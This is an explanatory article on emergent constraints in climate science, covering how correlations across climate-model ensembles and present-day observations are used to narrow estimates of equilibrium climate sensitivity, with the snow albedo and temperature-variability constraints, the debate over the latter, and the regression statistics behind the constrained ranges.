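# Emergent constraints: using present-day observations to narrow estimates of future climate sensitivity

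## What an emergent constraint is and why climate science uses them

An emergent constraint is an estimate of a future climate response, made by combining many climate models with a measurement of the present-day Earth. Researchers look across the models for a correlation between the future response and something that instruments can measure now. If they find one, they apply it to the real measurement to estimate the response. The usual target is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Estimates of ECS from climate models differ by a factor of about three, and four decades of better models and faster computers have not eliminated this spread.

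The idea dates from the early 2000s. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), lists more than fifty published examples. Constraints on ECS are by far the most common, but others concern the carbon that tropical forests will lose, the date of the first ice-free Arctic summer, or how much heavier extreme rain will become.

### Climate models and why they disagree

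A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice from equations, many of them standard physics such as the laws of fluid motion. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a whole planet, so the program divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and steps the contents of each box forward in time. Williamson and colleagues put the atmosphere of a typical recent model at about 200 by 200 boxes horizontally and 100 vertically, or four million in all. A box at the equator is about 200 km from east to west, far wider than an ordinary cumulus cloud, which is perhaps one kilometre across.

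Modellers represent processes too small for the boxes by parameterization. For clouds, they write a formula, part physics and part empirical fit, that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from quantities the model computes, such as the box's average temperature and humidity. There is usually more than one defensible formula, and each contains constants whose true values are uncertain. Modelling groups have made different choices, so their models warm by different amounts in response to the same rise in carbon dioxide.

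Clouds cause the most uncertainty because they affect both sides of the Earth's energy budget. They cool the surface by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared radiation. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences by the meteorologist Jule Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, assessed what models could establish about carbon dioxide. It calculated that 1% more cloud at all heights would cut the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 0.9 watts per square metre and its infrared loss by about 0.5. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would offset a tenth of the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, which is about 4 watts per square metre. A small error in estimating how cloud cover responds to warming therefore causes a large error in the predicted warming.

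The same report gives an example of how a parameterization choice can affect the rest of a model. Charney's group worked from five predictions, three by Syukuro Manabe's team at a US government laboratory in Princeton and two by James Hansen's team at NASA. The teams used different rules for cumulus convection, the process by which warm moist air rises into tall clouds. Manabe's models moved heat and moisture upward only where a layer of air was both saturated and unstable. Hansen's models let the air keep rising through unsaturated and stable layers, and left out the mixing with surrounding air that would have slowed it, so the clouds reached too high. With doubled carbon dioxide, low latitudes warmed by slightly more than 1.5°C in Manabe's models and by 2.5 to 3°C in Hansen's. Charney's group thought the convection rules might well explain the difference. When Hansen's team tried Manabe's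 rule in one of its own models, appreciably less water vapour and cloud reached high levels.

Modellers adjust the constants until the simulated clouds look right, but the 1979 report already pointed out that a model tuned to reproduce today's clouds may still get their response to more carbon dioxide wrong. Only some features of the present climate bear on the future response, and an emergent constraint is an attempt to find one that does.

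### Feedbacks and sensitivity

The direct effect of carbon dioxide is fairly well known. The uncertainty comes from feedbacks, changes caused by the warming that strengthen or weaken it. Charney and colleagues wrote the relation as

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where ΔT is the warming, ΔQ is the initial heating of about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra energy the Earth loses to space for each degree it warms. If the Earth did nothing but glow more brightly as it warmed, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and that roughly halves λ and brings the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight and take off perhaps another 0.3. The group settled on a λ of 1.7, give or take 0.8, and so on a warming of 2.4°C with a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

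That range is lopsided because λ is in the denominator. An error of 0.8 lowers the warming estimate by 0.8°C in one direction but raises it by 2.1°C in the other. Modest disagreement about feedbacks therefore leads to large disagreement about how much warming is possible at the high end.

ECS is this warming once the climate has settled into its new balance. A second measure, the transient climate response (TCR), is the warming at the moment of doubling when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. TCR is lower because the ocean is still absorbing heat then. It is also closer to what is happening to the atmosphere. Williamson and colleagues give a median TCR of 1.95 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) for the latest generation of models they cover.

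Finding a model's ECS directly would mean running it for thousands of simulated years, and few groups have the computing time for that. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual shortcut. Modellers abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide and run the model for 150 years. At first the planet absorbs far more energy than it radiates. As the surface warms, the planet radiates more and the imbalance shrinks. Researchers plot each year's imbalance against that year's warming, after subtracting any drift that the model shows without added carbon dioxide. They then fit a straight line and extend it to the point where the imbalance is zero and the warming would stop. If the line starts at 7 watts per square metre and drops by 1 watt per square metre for each degree of warming, it reaches zero at 7 K. A quadrupling is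 two doublings, so the ECS is half of that, 3.5 K.

The result depends slightly on how the line is fitted, because the points do not lie on a perfectly straight line. *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099 based on constrained CMIP6 projections*, a study that maps the world's climate zones, leaves out the first 20 years of each run and gets slightly higher values. The shortcut also tends to underestimate the true equilibrium warming. Schlund and colleagues cite an estimate that it is 6% too low, which also allows for the difference between quadrupling and doubling CO2. Williamson and colleagues cite a comparison with very long runs in which the true values were higher by a median of 17%. Nearly all published model values of ECS are approximations of this kind, but the error is small compared with the differences between models.

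### The range that would not shrink

Charney's group estimated an ECS of 1.5 to 4.5 K, most probably near 3 K. They derived this range informally, starting with a lower bound of 2 K from Manabe's models and an upper bound of 3.5 K from the more realistic of Hansen's models. They then allowed another 0.5 K on the low side, and 1 K on the high side because high clouds were so uncertain. They described the bounds from the models as "at best informed guesses".

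The guesses lasted until at least 2013, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave 1.5 to 4.5 K as its likely range. By then researchers had many more models to compare. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks the world's modelling groups to run the same experiments and collects the results. Each round yields a new ensemble of a few dozen models at most. CMIP3 informed the IPCC's report of 2007, CMIP5 the report of 2013 and CMIP6 the report of 2021, and CMIP7 is the next round.

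The models' ECS ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 K in CMIP5 and from 1.8 to 5.6 K in CMIP6. Meehl, Senior and colleagues, in *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response*, found the CMIP6 range to be the widest of any generation since the 1990s. Schlund and colleagues suggest that the range may have widened because many groups had changed how their models represent clouds outside the tropics, using more detailed physics.

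The Charney and IPCC ranges are judgements about the real Earth, whereas the CMIP ranges only run from the least to the most sensitive model. The Earth's sensitivity may lie outside the CMIP ranges, and the models within them are not necessarily equally likely to be right. In 2021 the IPCC weighed several kinds of evidence together and narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 K, even though the range across models had just grown.

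### Why climate models cannot learn the way weather models do

Weather forecasting had the same problem with parameterization and has largely overcome it. Williamson and colleagues use hurricanes as their example. Several models, each with its own approximations, forecast a storm's track and strength, and within days everyone can see which forecasts were good. After enough storms, some approximations have a clearly better record, so modellers rebuild their models around them and the forecasts converge. Seven decades of this have made weather forecasts much better. The equations of motion in weather models are almost identical to those used for the atmosphere in climate models, so the physics is not what limits climate prediction.

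Climate modellers have no outcomes against which to check their predictions for the coming century. If they waited to see which value of ECS was correct, they would learn the answer too late to use it, and from only one case. A climate model also has many more interacting parts than a weather model, including the deep ocean, ice sheets and vegetation. Adjusting one part can change how another behaves for reasons that are hard to trace.

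Some researchers get around this by giving more weight to models that simulate the present climate well. Others estimate sensitivity from past warming, with little or no use of large climate models. An emergent constraint still uses the models, but it replaces the outcome, which can't be observed yet, with a quantity that can already be measured and that correlates with the outcome across the models.

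### How the method works

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand on graph paper.

1. Choose a target Y, such as ECS, and a predictor X that instruments can measure today and that the models also simulate.
2. For each model in the ensemble, calculate X from its simulation of the recent climate and Y from its simulation of the future. Plot the model as one point, with X along the bottom and Y up the side.
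3. If the points lie close to a line, fit the line. This is the emergent relationship, Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the line and ε is the distance of each model from it.
4. Mark the value of X measured on the real Earth on the bottom axis.
5. Go up from that mark to the line and across to the side axis, and read off Y.

The result is a range whose width depends on the measurement error and the scatter of the models around the line. When both are small, the range can be much narrower than the original spread of the models.

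The word "emergent" refers to the third step. Each model supplies only one point, so the relationship appears only when many models are compared. The method therefore depends on the models' faults, because if every model had the same snow, clouds and ocean, the points would coincide and there would be no line to fit. The models have to differ in X by much more than the error in measuring it, and the real value should preferably fall well inside their range, so that the line doesn't have to be extended beyond the models.

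Applying the line to the Earth is the hard step, because the line is fitted only to models. Using it to estimate Y assumes that X and Y are related in the real climate in the same way as in the models, and agreement among models cannot prove that by itself. Confidence in this assumption has to come from a physical reason for the relationship that would apply to the real planet as well as to simulated ones.

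### Snow as the model success

Schlund and colleagues trace the method to two papers. Myles Allen and William Ingram applied the idea to the global water cycle in 2002, and Hall and Qu (2006) applied it to snow in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*. Researchers hold up the snow constraint, where the method worked well, as the model for the rest.

Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. It is high for fresh snow and low for bare soil or forest. When the climate warms, snow cover retreats, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and the extra heat melts more snow. Measuring the strength of this feedback directly would require about a century of albedo observations under strong human-caused warming, and those do not exist. Hall and Qu noticed that a very similar process occurs every year between late winter and summer, when the sun climbs,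 the northern continents warm, the snow retreats, and the darker ground speeds up the warming. Satellites had already recorded about twenty of these seasonal cycles.

To compare the two, Hall and Qu split the feedback into two factors. The first is how much a change in the brightness of the ground changes the brightness of the planet as seen from space, given the atmosphere in between. In most models, the change at the top of the atmosphere was about half the change at the ground, to within 10%. The second factor is how much the ground darkens for each degree of warming. This varied threefold among the models, with no sign of clustering around a central value. Almost all of the disagreement about the feedback therefore came from differences in how the models treated snow and the land surface.

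They then calculated this second factor twice for each of 17 CMIP3 models, using land north of 30°N. For the predictor X, they divided the April-to-May change in average albedo by the April-to-May change in temperature in each model's simulation of the 20th century. For the target Y, they divided the change in April albedo between the 20th and 22nd centuries by the change in April temperature, using runs where greenhouse gases keep rising until 2100. The points fell close to a straight line, with a squared correlation (r²) of 0.92, meaning that differences in the seasonal quantity accounted for 92% of the variance in the long-term one.

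The slope of the line was also nearly one. If a model's land surface lost one percentage point of reflectivity per degree of warming between April and May, it also lost about one point per degree over two centuries of warming. This is expected if spring melt and long-term snow loss are the same process. The snow responds to the temperature, whether the warming comes from the spring sun or from greenhouse gases. Snow on land also adjusts to warmer air almost at once, so it is close to balance with the temperature over both two months and two centuries. The deep ocean adjusts too slowly for a two-month change to indicate its long-term response in the same way.

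There is also a plausible reason for the models' order. Hall and Qu had preliminary evidence that the strength of the feedback varied with the albedo each group had assigned to deep snow. If a model's snow reflects too little sunlight, it contrasts less with bare ground, so losing it increases the sunlight absorbed by less. That error weakens the feedback both in April and May of every year and in the 22nd century.

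Hall and Qu measured the feedback using albedo from nearly 20 years of satellite data and temperature from a reconstruction based on weather observations. Three models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had a feedback significantly weaker than observed, and three had one that was too strong, though by no more than 20%. The satellite instruments measured reflected light at a single visible wavelength, so researchers had to infer the rest of the spectrum. Hall and Qu could not quantify the resulting error, but they argued that it was unlikely to explain the gap between the observations and the models with the weakest feedback, since the satellites would have to be overstating the darkening from April to May by a factor of two.

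Researchers have since tested the relationship on the next two generations of models. Williamson and colleagues plot the same two quantities for CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 and find a strong linear relationship in all three. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found it just as strong in CMIP6 as before, even though the models' overall sensitivity had risen. Many constraints on ECS itself fared much worse in such tests.

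Snow, however, accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in ECS. Thackeray and colleagues put the total northern albedo feedback in CMIP6 at about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with snow and sea ice contributing similar amounts. Williamson and colleagues quote cloud feedback estimates for the same generation of models that range from −0.36 to 1.17 in the same units. The snow feedback is less than a tenth as large as that range. Snow feedback matters far more regionally, and Hall and Qu noted that it may account for nearly half the simulated warming over large, heavily populated parts of the northern continents.

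Hall and Qu also hoped that modelling groups would correct the springtime errors in their models, which looked easy to fix. The tight correlation implied that the models would then converge on the long-term feedback as well. The IPCC (2007) reported the finding the following year. Yet fifteen years after Hall and Qu's paper, Thackeray and colleagues found the spread in the seasonal feedback largely unchanged between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Some models had improved, but a few outliers with poor snow cover or surface albedo kept the range as wide as before.

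## Deriving the expected relationship from physics

Most of the climate adjusts to warming far more slowly than snow does. A single warm year barely changes the carbon in a forest, for example, so researchers need a way to convert a short-term change into a long-term one. A simple physical model can sometimes do this by predicting the form of the emergent relationship. Researchers can then test the prediction, made before they see the climate models' results, against the ensemble. A correlation that passes this test is less likely to be a coincidence than one found by searching through the models' output.

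### One equation with one timescale

Williamson and colleagues set out the simplest version in their review. Let V be something in the climate that can build up or run down, such as the surface temperature or the carbon stored in tropical land. Let z be a condition that affects it, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. V changes only when the flow in differs from the flow out. Close to a stable balance, a change in z alters the net flow by μ for each unit of z. A departure of V from its balance also alters the flow, in the direction that restores the balance. With nothing else going on, this would shrink the departure to about a third of its size in a time τ. If V and z now stand for the departures from balance, then

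dV/dt + V/τ = μz

where dV/dt is the rate at which V changes. Suppose that z shifts by a fixed amount and stays there. V moves until the two effects cancel and dV/dt is zero, which leaves V = τμz. The sensitivity ξ, the eventual change in V for each unit of z, is therefore

ξ = τμ

The eventual response is the immediate effect on the flow, μ, multiplied by the time that disturbances last, τ. Researchers can often estimate μ from short records, but if two models have the same μ and disturbances last twice as long in one of them, that model will be twice as sensitive. Researchers have used year-to-year variations in carbon dioxide to estimate how much carbon tropical land will lose. This can work if τ is about the same in every model, because ranking the models by μ then also ranks them by their eventual response.

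Global temperature fits the same equation. Its energy budget is C dT/dt = Q − λT, where C is the heat capacity of the surface layer that warms, Q is the forcing (any externally imposed change in the planet's energy budget), and λ is the same as in Charney's formula. Dividing by C gives τ = C/λ and μ = 1/C, so ξ = 1/λ. A planet with a small λ is therefore both more sensitive to carbon dioxide and slower to recover from a random warm year, and constraints on ECS from temperature variability rely on this link.

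### Seasons, trends and noise

The prediction depends on how z varies. For a regular cycle such as the seasons, let a_V and a_z be the sizes of the swings in V and z, and let ω be 2π divided by the length of the cycle. Then

ξ = (a_V / a_z) √(1 + ω²τ²)

If V adjusts within a week, the square root exceeds 1 by less than 1% for a yearly cycle, so the seasonal ratio almost equals the long-term sensitivity. This is the case for snow. If V takes four years to adjust, the square root is about 25. The seasons reverse long before V has fully responded, so its seasonal swing is about a twenty-fifth of the eventual response and its peak comes almost three months late. A seasonal constraint on such a quantity can be no more accurate than the estimate of τ.

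For a steady trend, in which z rises by γ each year, the prediction after an initial adjustment is

ξ = V / (γ(t − τ))

where t is the number of years since the trend began. V follows z with a delay of τ years. If z has risen for 50 years and τ is 10, V has reached the value that would balance the z of ten years ago, so the right divisor is 40 years of rise. Constraints that use the recorded warming trend have this general form.

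Random variation is the least obvious case. Assume that z is white noise, so that its value in one year has no bearing on the next. V still has some persistence, because each disturbance takes time to fade. A convenient measure of persistence is the one-year autocorrelation α, the correlation between each year's value and the following year's. With σ for a standard deviation, the equation gives α = e^(−1/τ) and

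ξ = (σ_V / σ_z) √(2τ) = (σ_V / σ_z) √(2 / (−ln α))

A more sensitive system varies more widely under the same random forcing, and its anomalies last longer. The second form of the equation is useful because it does not contain τ, so the only information it requires about V is a record of V's fluctuations.

### The fluctuation-dissipation theorem

The formula for noise is a case of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result in statistical physics connecting a system's response to a small outside push with its spontaneous fluctuations. Einstein's 1905 work on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, is an early example. The collisions that jostle a particle also slow it when it is pulled through the liquid, so the jitter contains information about the drag. In the climate, the feedbacks that damp a random warm year also limit the warming from carbon dioxide.

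Strictly, the theorem holds only for linear systems near equilibrium. The push must be small enough for the response to be proportional to it, and the fluctuations must come from a system whose average is not drifting. The formula above also assumes white noise and a single timescale. The instrumental record meets these conditions poorly, since it covers about 150 years, far less than the theorem typically requires for a good estimate, and the average climate has been changing for much of that time.

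Physicists have nevertheless wanted to apply the theorem to the climate since 1975, when Cecil Leith proposed doing so. In 2007, Stephen Schwartz tried to calculate ECS directly from the temperature record, as Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) recount in *What could we learn about climate sensitivity from variability*. Critics showed that his method did not reliably recover the known sensitivities of climate models, and most researchers did not pursue the idea for a decade.

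### A constraint from temperature variability

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, took it up again, using climate models to supply what the record could not. They treated the year-to-year forcing of the climate by weather as white noise with standard deviation σ_Q. The energy budget equation then gives

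ECS = √2 (Q₂ₓ / σ_Q) Ψ, where Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

Q₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, σ_T is the standard deviation of the annual global temperature, and α is its one-year autocorrelation. Ψ (psi) is the predictor, in kelvins.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the temperature in one model varies by 0.10 K from year to year and has an autocorrelation of 0.5. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, the square root of 0.69 is 0.83, and Ψ is 0.10 / 0.83, or 0.12 K. In another model the temperature varies by 0.12 K and the autocorrelation is 0.6, which gives a Ψ of 0.17 K. Both the wider variation and the greater persistence raise Ψ. Cox and colleagues found a slope of about 12 K of ECS per kelvin of Ψ, so the second model's ECS should be about 0.6 K higher.

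Ψ can be calculated for the Earth, but the multiplier in front of it can't, because satellite records are too short to give a reliable σ_Q and the forcing from a doubling of CO₂ can't be observed until it happens. Across the CMIP5 models, however, the ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q was only weakly correlated with ECS, so Cox and colleagues treated it as constant at its mean of about 8.7 and predicted a slope of 12.2. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, later traced the weakness of the relationship in CMIP6 to this assumption.

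For the test, Cox and colleagues used 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre, so that centres with many models would not dominate. Where a centre had several, they chose the one whose simulated warming best matched the record. Models with high and low sensitivity reproduced the warming since the 19th century about equally well, so they could not be told apart by their fit to the record. The fluctuations around the warming looked more promising for distinguishing them.

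The team moved a 55-year window along the annual temperatures from 1880 to 2016. In each position they subtracted a straight line (detrending) to isolate the fluctuations around the trend, and calculated Ψ from them. They averaged the results for each model and did the same for the observed record. More sensitive models had larger values of Ψ, with a correlation of 0.77 and a slope of 12.1 for ECS against Ψ. The observed value fell among those of the less sensitive models, which gave an ECS estimate of 2.8 K, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 K and a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.0 K. The 66% range is 60% narrower than the IPCC's likely range at the time. The team put the chance of an ECS above 4 K at less than 1 in 40, compared with about 1 in 4 implied by the IPCC's range.

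### The dispute over what Ψ measures

Three groups published objections in the same journal that year, most of them about detrending. The theory applies to internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces without outside forcing, but the temperature record also contains the effects of volcanic eruptions, greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles, many of them pollution, that mostly cool the surface). Detrending was supposed to remove these effects. Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018), in *Assumptions for emergent constraints*, showed that it left some of them in, and that removing them with better methods slightly weakened the relationship.

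Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, demonstrated the problem with ten runs of one model. The runs had the same forcing but different random weather, so averaging them largely cancelled the weather and left the forced response. When the team subtracted that average from one run instead of a straight line, Ψ was lower after about 1950, because the straight line had not removed all of the forced response.

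They then calculated Ψ in control runs, which hold carbon dioxide and all other forcing at pre-industrial levels, so every fluctuation is internal. Ψ still correlated with ECS, at 0.80, which supports the basic theory. But the models' values of Ψ were closer together than in the historical runs, and the line was steeper. Applying the observed Ψ to that line gave a 95% range for ECS of 2.6 to 5.4 K, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 K from the historical runs. Record length also affected the correlation. When Po-Chedley and colleagues drew random 137-year pieces from the control runs, to match the period from 1880 to 2016, only about 7% of the samples gave a correlation as high as the published 0.77.

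Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues, in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, left out the last forty years of the record, when human influence was strongest. With data from 1880 to 1975, they obtained an ECS of 3.2 ± 0.7 K. The models gave 3.3 ± 0.7 K without any constraint, so the observations barely changed the estimate. The estimate also varied with the width of the window, from 3.4 K for 5 years to 2.5 K for 25 years and 2.9 K for 75 years. Cox and colleagues had preferred a 55-year window because it gave the narrowest range and a slope close to the predicted one.

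Rypdal and colleagues doubted that the slope justified this choice. In the theory, ECS is proportional to Ψ, so the line should pass through the origin. The fitted line includes an added constant that has no basis in the theory. This constant contributes 1.2 K of the published ECS of 2.8 K. The other 1.6 K is the slope multiplied by the observed Ψ of about 0.13 K.

The choice of models was another weak point. When Po-Chedley and colleagues added six models that the original paper had listed but left out of its main analysis, the share of the variance in ECS explained by Ψ dropped from 59% to 42%. Adding five more models lowered it further. They also pointed out that models from the same centre can differ widely in both Ψ and ECS, which undermines the reason for using only one model per centre. Cox and colleagues had reported in their paper that using all 39 available runs made the relationship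 slightly weaker but gave a very similar estimate of ECS.

Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) conceded in *Cox et al. reply* that forced variability remained after detrending, but argued that it helps. If every model receives the same volcanic eruptions and greenhouse gases, the more sensitive ones respond more strongly, which separates the models in order of sensitivity. In simple models tuned to imitate the CMIP5 ensemble, they showed that shared forcing tightened the relationship between Ψ and ECS. The argument holds for the models, but the constraint now also requires the Earth to have experienced much the same forcing as they did, and the size of the aerosol forcing in particular is uncertain.

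### Adding a deep ocean

The energy budget equation treats the climate as one well-mixed box, which poorly describes how the ocean takes up heat over decades. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, asked whether the link between Ψ and ECS was an artefact of that simplification. They solved the equations for two more realistic models, one with a second box for the deep ocean and one in which heat diffuses gradually downward. Ψ was no longer strictly proportional to ECS in either model, but the relationship stayed close to a straight line over the range of parameters that fits the CMIP5 models. The two-box model has a fast timescale of about 4 years and a slow one of about 250, and Ψ depends almost entirely on the fast one. The 55-year window lies between these timescales, which partly justifies its use.

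This work makes the match between the predicted slope of 12.2 and the fitted slope of 12.1 look less impressive. Including a deep ocean means dividing the predicted slope by the share of the response that occurs on the fast timescale, typically about 0.6, which makes the slope about two-thirds steeper.

The same analysis explains why control runs and historical runs have different slopes. In the theory, the slope is inversely proportional to the forcing, and historical runs contain more forcing. When Williamson and colleagues divided each model's Ψ by an estimate of the forcing in its run, the two slopes became very similar. The real record also contains forced variability, so the historical runs are the fairer comparison, and the range of 2.6 to 5.4 K from the control runs is probably too high. The control-run range still shows how much the estimate depends on forcing that the original derivation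 left out.

Annan and colleagues ran the two-layer ocean model over a wider range of sensitivities, from 0 to 10 K, with a thousand simulations at each value. They too found a nearly straight line between about 2 and 4 K, perhaps even 5 K, but Ψ levelled off above that because a warm surface anomaly loses heat to the deep ocean as well as to space. The loss to the deep ocean is about 0.9 watts per square metre per degree in their model, whatever the sensitivity. Raising ECS from 2 to 4 K halves the loss to space, from 1.85 to 0.93, but cuts the total by only a third. Going from 4 to 8 K cuts the total by a quarter. Each doubling of ECS would halve the total and double Ψ if there were no deep ocean, but the added heat loss makes the fluctuations of highly sensitive climates hard to tell apart.

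Chance makes this worse, because two 150-year simulations of the same climate with different random weather give different values of Ψ, and the difference grows with sensitivity. A climate with an ECS of 5 K or more can easily produce a modest Ψ. Ordinary linear regression assumes that the true relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around it is constant, and neither assumption holds here.

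To test how well the temperature record could constrain ECS at best, Annan and colleagues assumed that the simple model was a perfect copy of the climate and that the measurements had no error. In an unforced climate with a Ψ of 0.1 K, the 5 to 95% range for ECS was 1.8 to 8.1 K. Using every annual temperature instead of a single summary number barely narrowed it. Forced variability did narrow the range, as Cox and colleagues had argued it would. But with the observed Ψ of 0.13 K, historical forcing and realistic uncertainty about the other parameters, the 95% range was still 0.9 to 5.1 K, compared with the published 1.6 to 4.0 K. The long upper tail comes from ocean physics, and no choice of statistic removes it. Temperature variability is therefore some evidence about ECS, mainly about whether it is very low, but it can't exclude values above 4 K as firmly as the 2018 paper did.

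### Predicting one response from another

Ψ was meant to describe an undisturbed climate. *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (Ragone and Lucarini, 2026) calls this kind of constraint static, because it relates the target's response to the predictor's statistics in that undisturbed state. A dynamic constraint relates the responses of two quantities to the same forcing, as when researchers use the warming so far to estimate future warming. Physicists had the fluctuation-dissipation theorem as a basis for static constraints, but they had no general account of when a dynamic constraint should exist.

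Ragone and Lucarini start from linear response theory, which applies when the forcing is weak enough for responses to be proportional to it. Each quantity then has a Green's function, its response over time to one brief pulse of forcing. Any longer forcing is a series of pulses, so adding up the responses to all of them gives the full response. If two quantities respond to the same forcing, the forcing can be eliminated from the pair of equations. What remains is a direct link between the target Y and the predictor X:

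Y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(s) X(t − s) ds

The target's response today is a weighted sum of the predictor's responses up to today, and G gives the weight for each delay s. The usual dynamic constraint, in which Y is a fixed multiple of X, is the special case where only the present value of X matters.

The formula works only if G is zero for negative delays. Otherwise the sum would have to include future values of the predictor, which aren't known yet. For some pairs of predictor and target, G doesn't meet this condition. Roughly speaking, this happens when some pattern of forcing over time changes the target but not the predictor, because the predictor's history then lacks information that the target depends on. The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other, so X may predict Y even when Y can't predict X.

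They tested this on a coarse version of the Max Planck Institute's climate model. From 20 runs with a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, they calculated G for several pairs of quantities. They then used G to predict what happened in 20 other runs, where carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it had doubled. With yearly averages, global temperature and global precipitation could not predict each other at all. With averages over ten years or more, temperature predicted precipitation almost perfectly. Predicting temperature from precipitation took averages of at least 20 years. Averaging helps because it removes the fast variations in which the two quantities are mismatched.

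The third quantity was the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. After the sudden doubling, it weakened for about a century and then slowly recovered, while the temperature kept rising. A plot of one against the other therefore doubles back, and a search for a simple correlation would probably miss the relationship. Yet the history of temperature, averaged over ten years or more, predicted the circulation well, whereas the circulation never predicted temperature properly, however long the averages.

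These results come from a single model, so they cannot show that G is nearly the same in every model and on the real Earth, which an emergent constraint also requires. A successful prediction does not mean that the predictor causes the target to change, since both respond to the carbon dioxide.

The theory may explain why spurious constraints, those with no evident physical link between predictor and target, are so common. The condition on G depends mainly on the predictor. If every pattern of forcing changes the predictor, then the predictor can predict almost anything else that responds to the same forcing, even without a physical link. Ragone and Lucarini offer this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, a predictor's success with one target is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the same predictor would have succeeded with many other targets.

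## Fitting the relationship and calculating the constrained range

Researchers use much the same calculation whether a relationship comes from a physical theory or from a search through model output. The width of the constrained range depends on the quality of the data and on statistical choices that researchers often don't report.

### What a useful fit needs

The snow constraint easily meets the two basic conditions, which are that the models' spread in X is much larger than the measurement error and that the observed value is well inside the models' range. In *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018) redid the snow constraint with 25 CMIP5 models. The models' values of X, the seasonal feedback, had a standard deviation of 0.244 percentage points of albedo per degree, and the error in the observed value was 0.04, about a sixth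 of that. Each model's X should also be precise, which is a problem when it comes from a short simulation, because random weather adds noise.

The target has to vary widely too, because if the models nearly agree on Y, the observation has little to narrow.

The models should also be numerous, independent and comparable. Williamson and colleagues give the example of an ensemble in which only half the models simulate the nitrogen cycle, so a single line is unlikely to fit both halves.

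### From the line to a range

Schlund and colleagues set out the standard calculation. The first step is ordinary least squares, which finds the intercept a and slope b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line as small as possible. The typical distance that remains is s, where

s² = Σ(Y_m − a − bX_m)² / (M − 2)

M is the number of models, and X_m and Y_m are the values for model m. The next step is the prediction error σ_f, the uncertainty in Y for a climate whose X is known exactly to be x:

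σ_f² = s² [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(X_m − x̄)²]

Here x̄ is the models' average X. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the possibility that the Earth lies as far from the line as a typical model does. The 1/M accounts for error in the height of the line, and the last term for error in its slope, which matters more the further x is from the average. With 16 models and an x half a standard deviation from the average, σ_f is only 4% larger than s. At three standard deviations it is 29% larger, even assuming the relationship stays straight that far out.

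The true X on Earth is uncertain as well. Researchers usually describe it with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the measured value x_obs, with a standard deviation σ_o. To combine the two uncertainties, they consider every possible true value x, take the distribution of Y that the line gives for it, and weight that distribution by the probability of x:

p(Y) = ∫ p(Y | x) p(x | x_obs) dx

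They often do this sum numerically. If both distributions are normal and σ_f is treated as constant, it has an exact answer, which is another normal distribution with

mean = a + b x_obs

standard deviation = √(σ_f² + b²σ_o²)

The measurement error is multiplied by the slope because a steep line turns a small error in X into a large error in Y.

σ_o is often too small because instruments have gaps in coverage, records are short, and different satellite products may share the same bias. Schlund and colleagues followed the original papers in using one combination of datasets for each constraint, and they expected their own error estimates to be too low as a result.

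### An invented example

Suppose the models in an ensemble have a mean ECS of 3.3 K with a standard deviation of 0.8 K. The observed X is 0.5 standard deviations above the models' mean X, and its error is 0.3 in the same units. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are enough models to ignore the error in the fitted line.

If the correlation r is 0.6, the slope is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 K of ECS per standard deviation of X. The central estimate is 3.3 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 3.54 K. The scatter around the line is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.64 K, and the measurement error contributes 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.14 K. Combining the two gives √(0.64² + 0.14²) = 0.66 K, so the constrained ECS is 3.54 ± 0.66 K. The constraint changes the 66% range from 2.5 to 4.1 K to 2.9 to 4.2 K.

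With a correlation of 0.9, the same steps give 3.66 ± 0.41 K and a 66% range of 3.3 to 4.1 K. This cuts the standard deviation by almost half. The correlation of 0.6 cut it by only 18%, even though a plot of the models would show an obvious upward trend.

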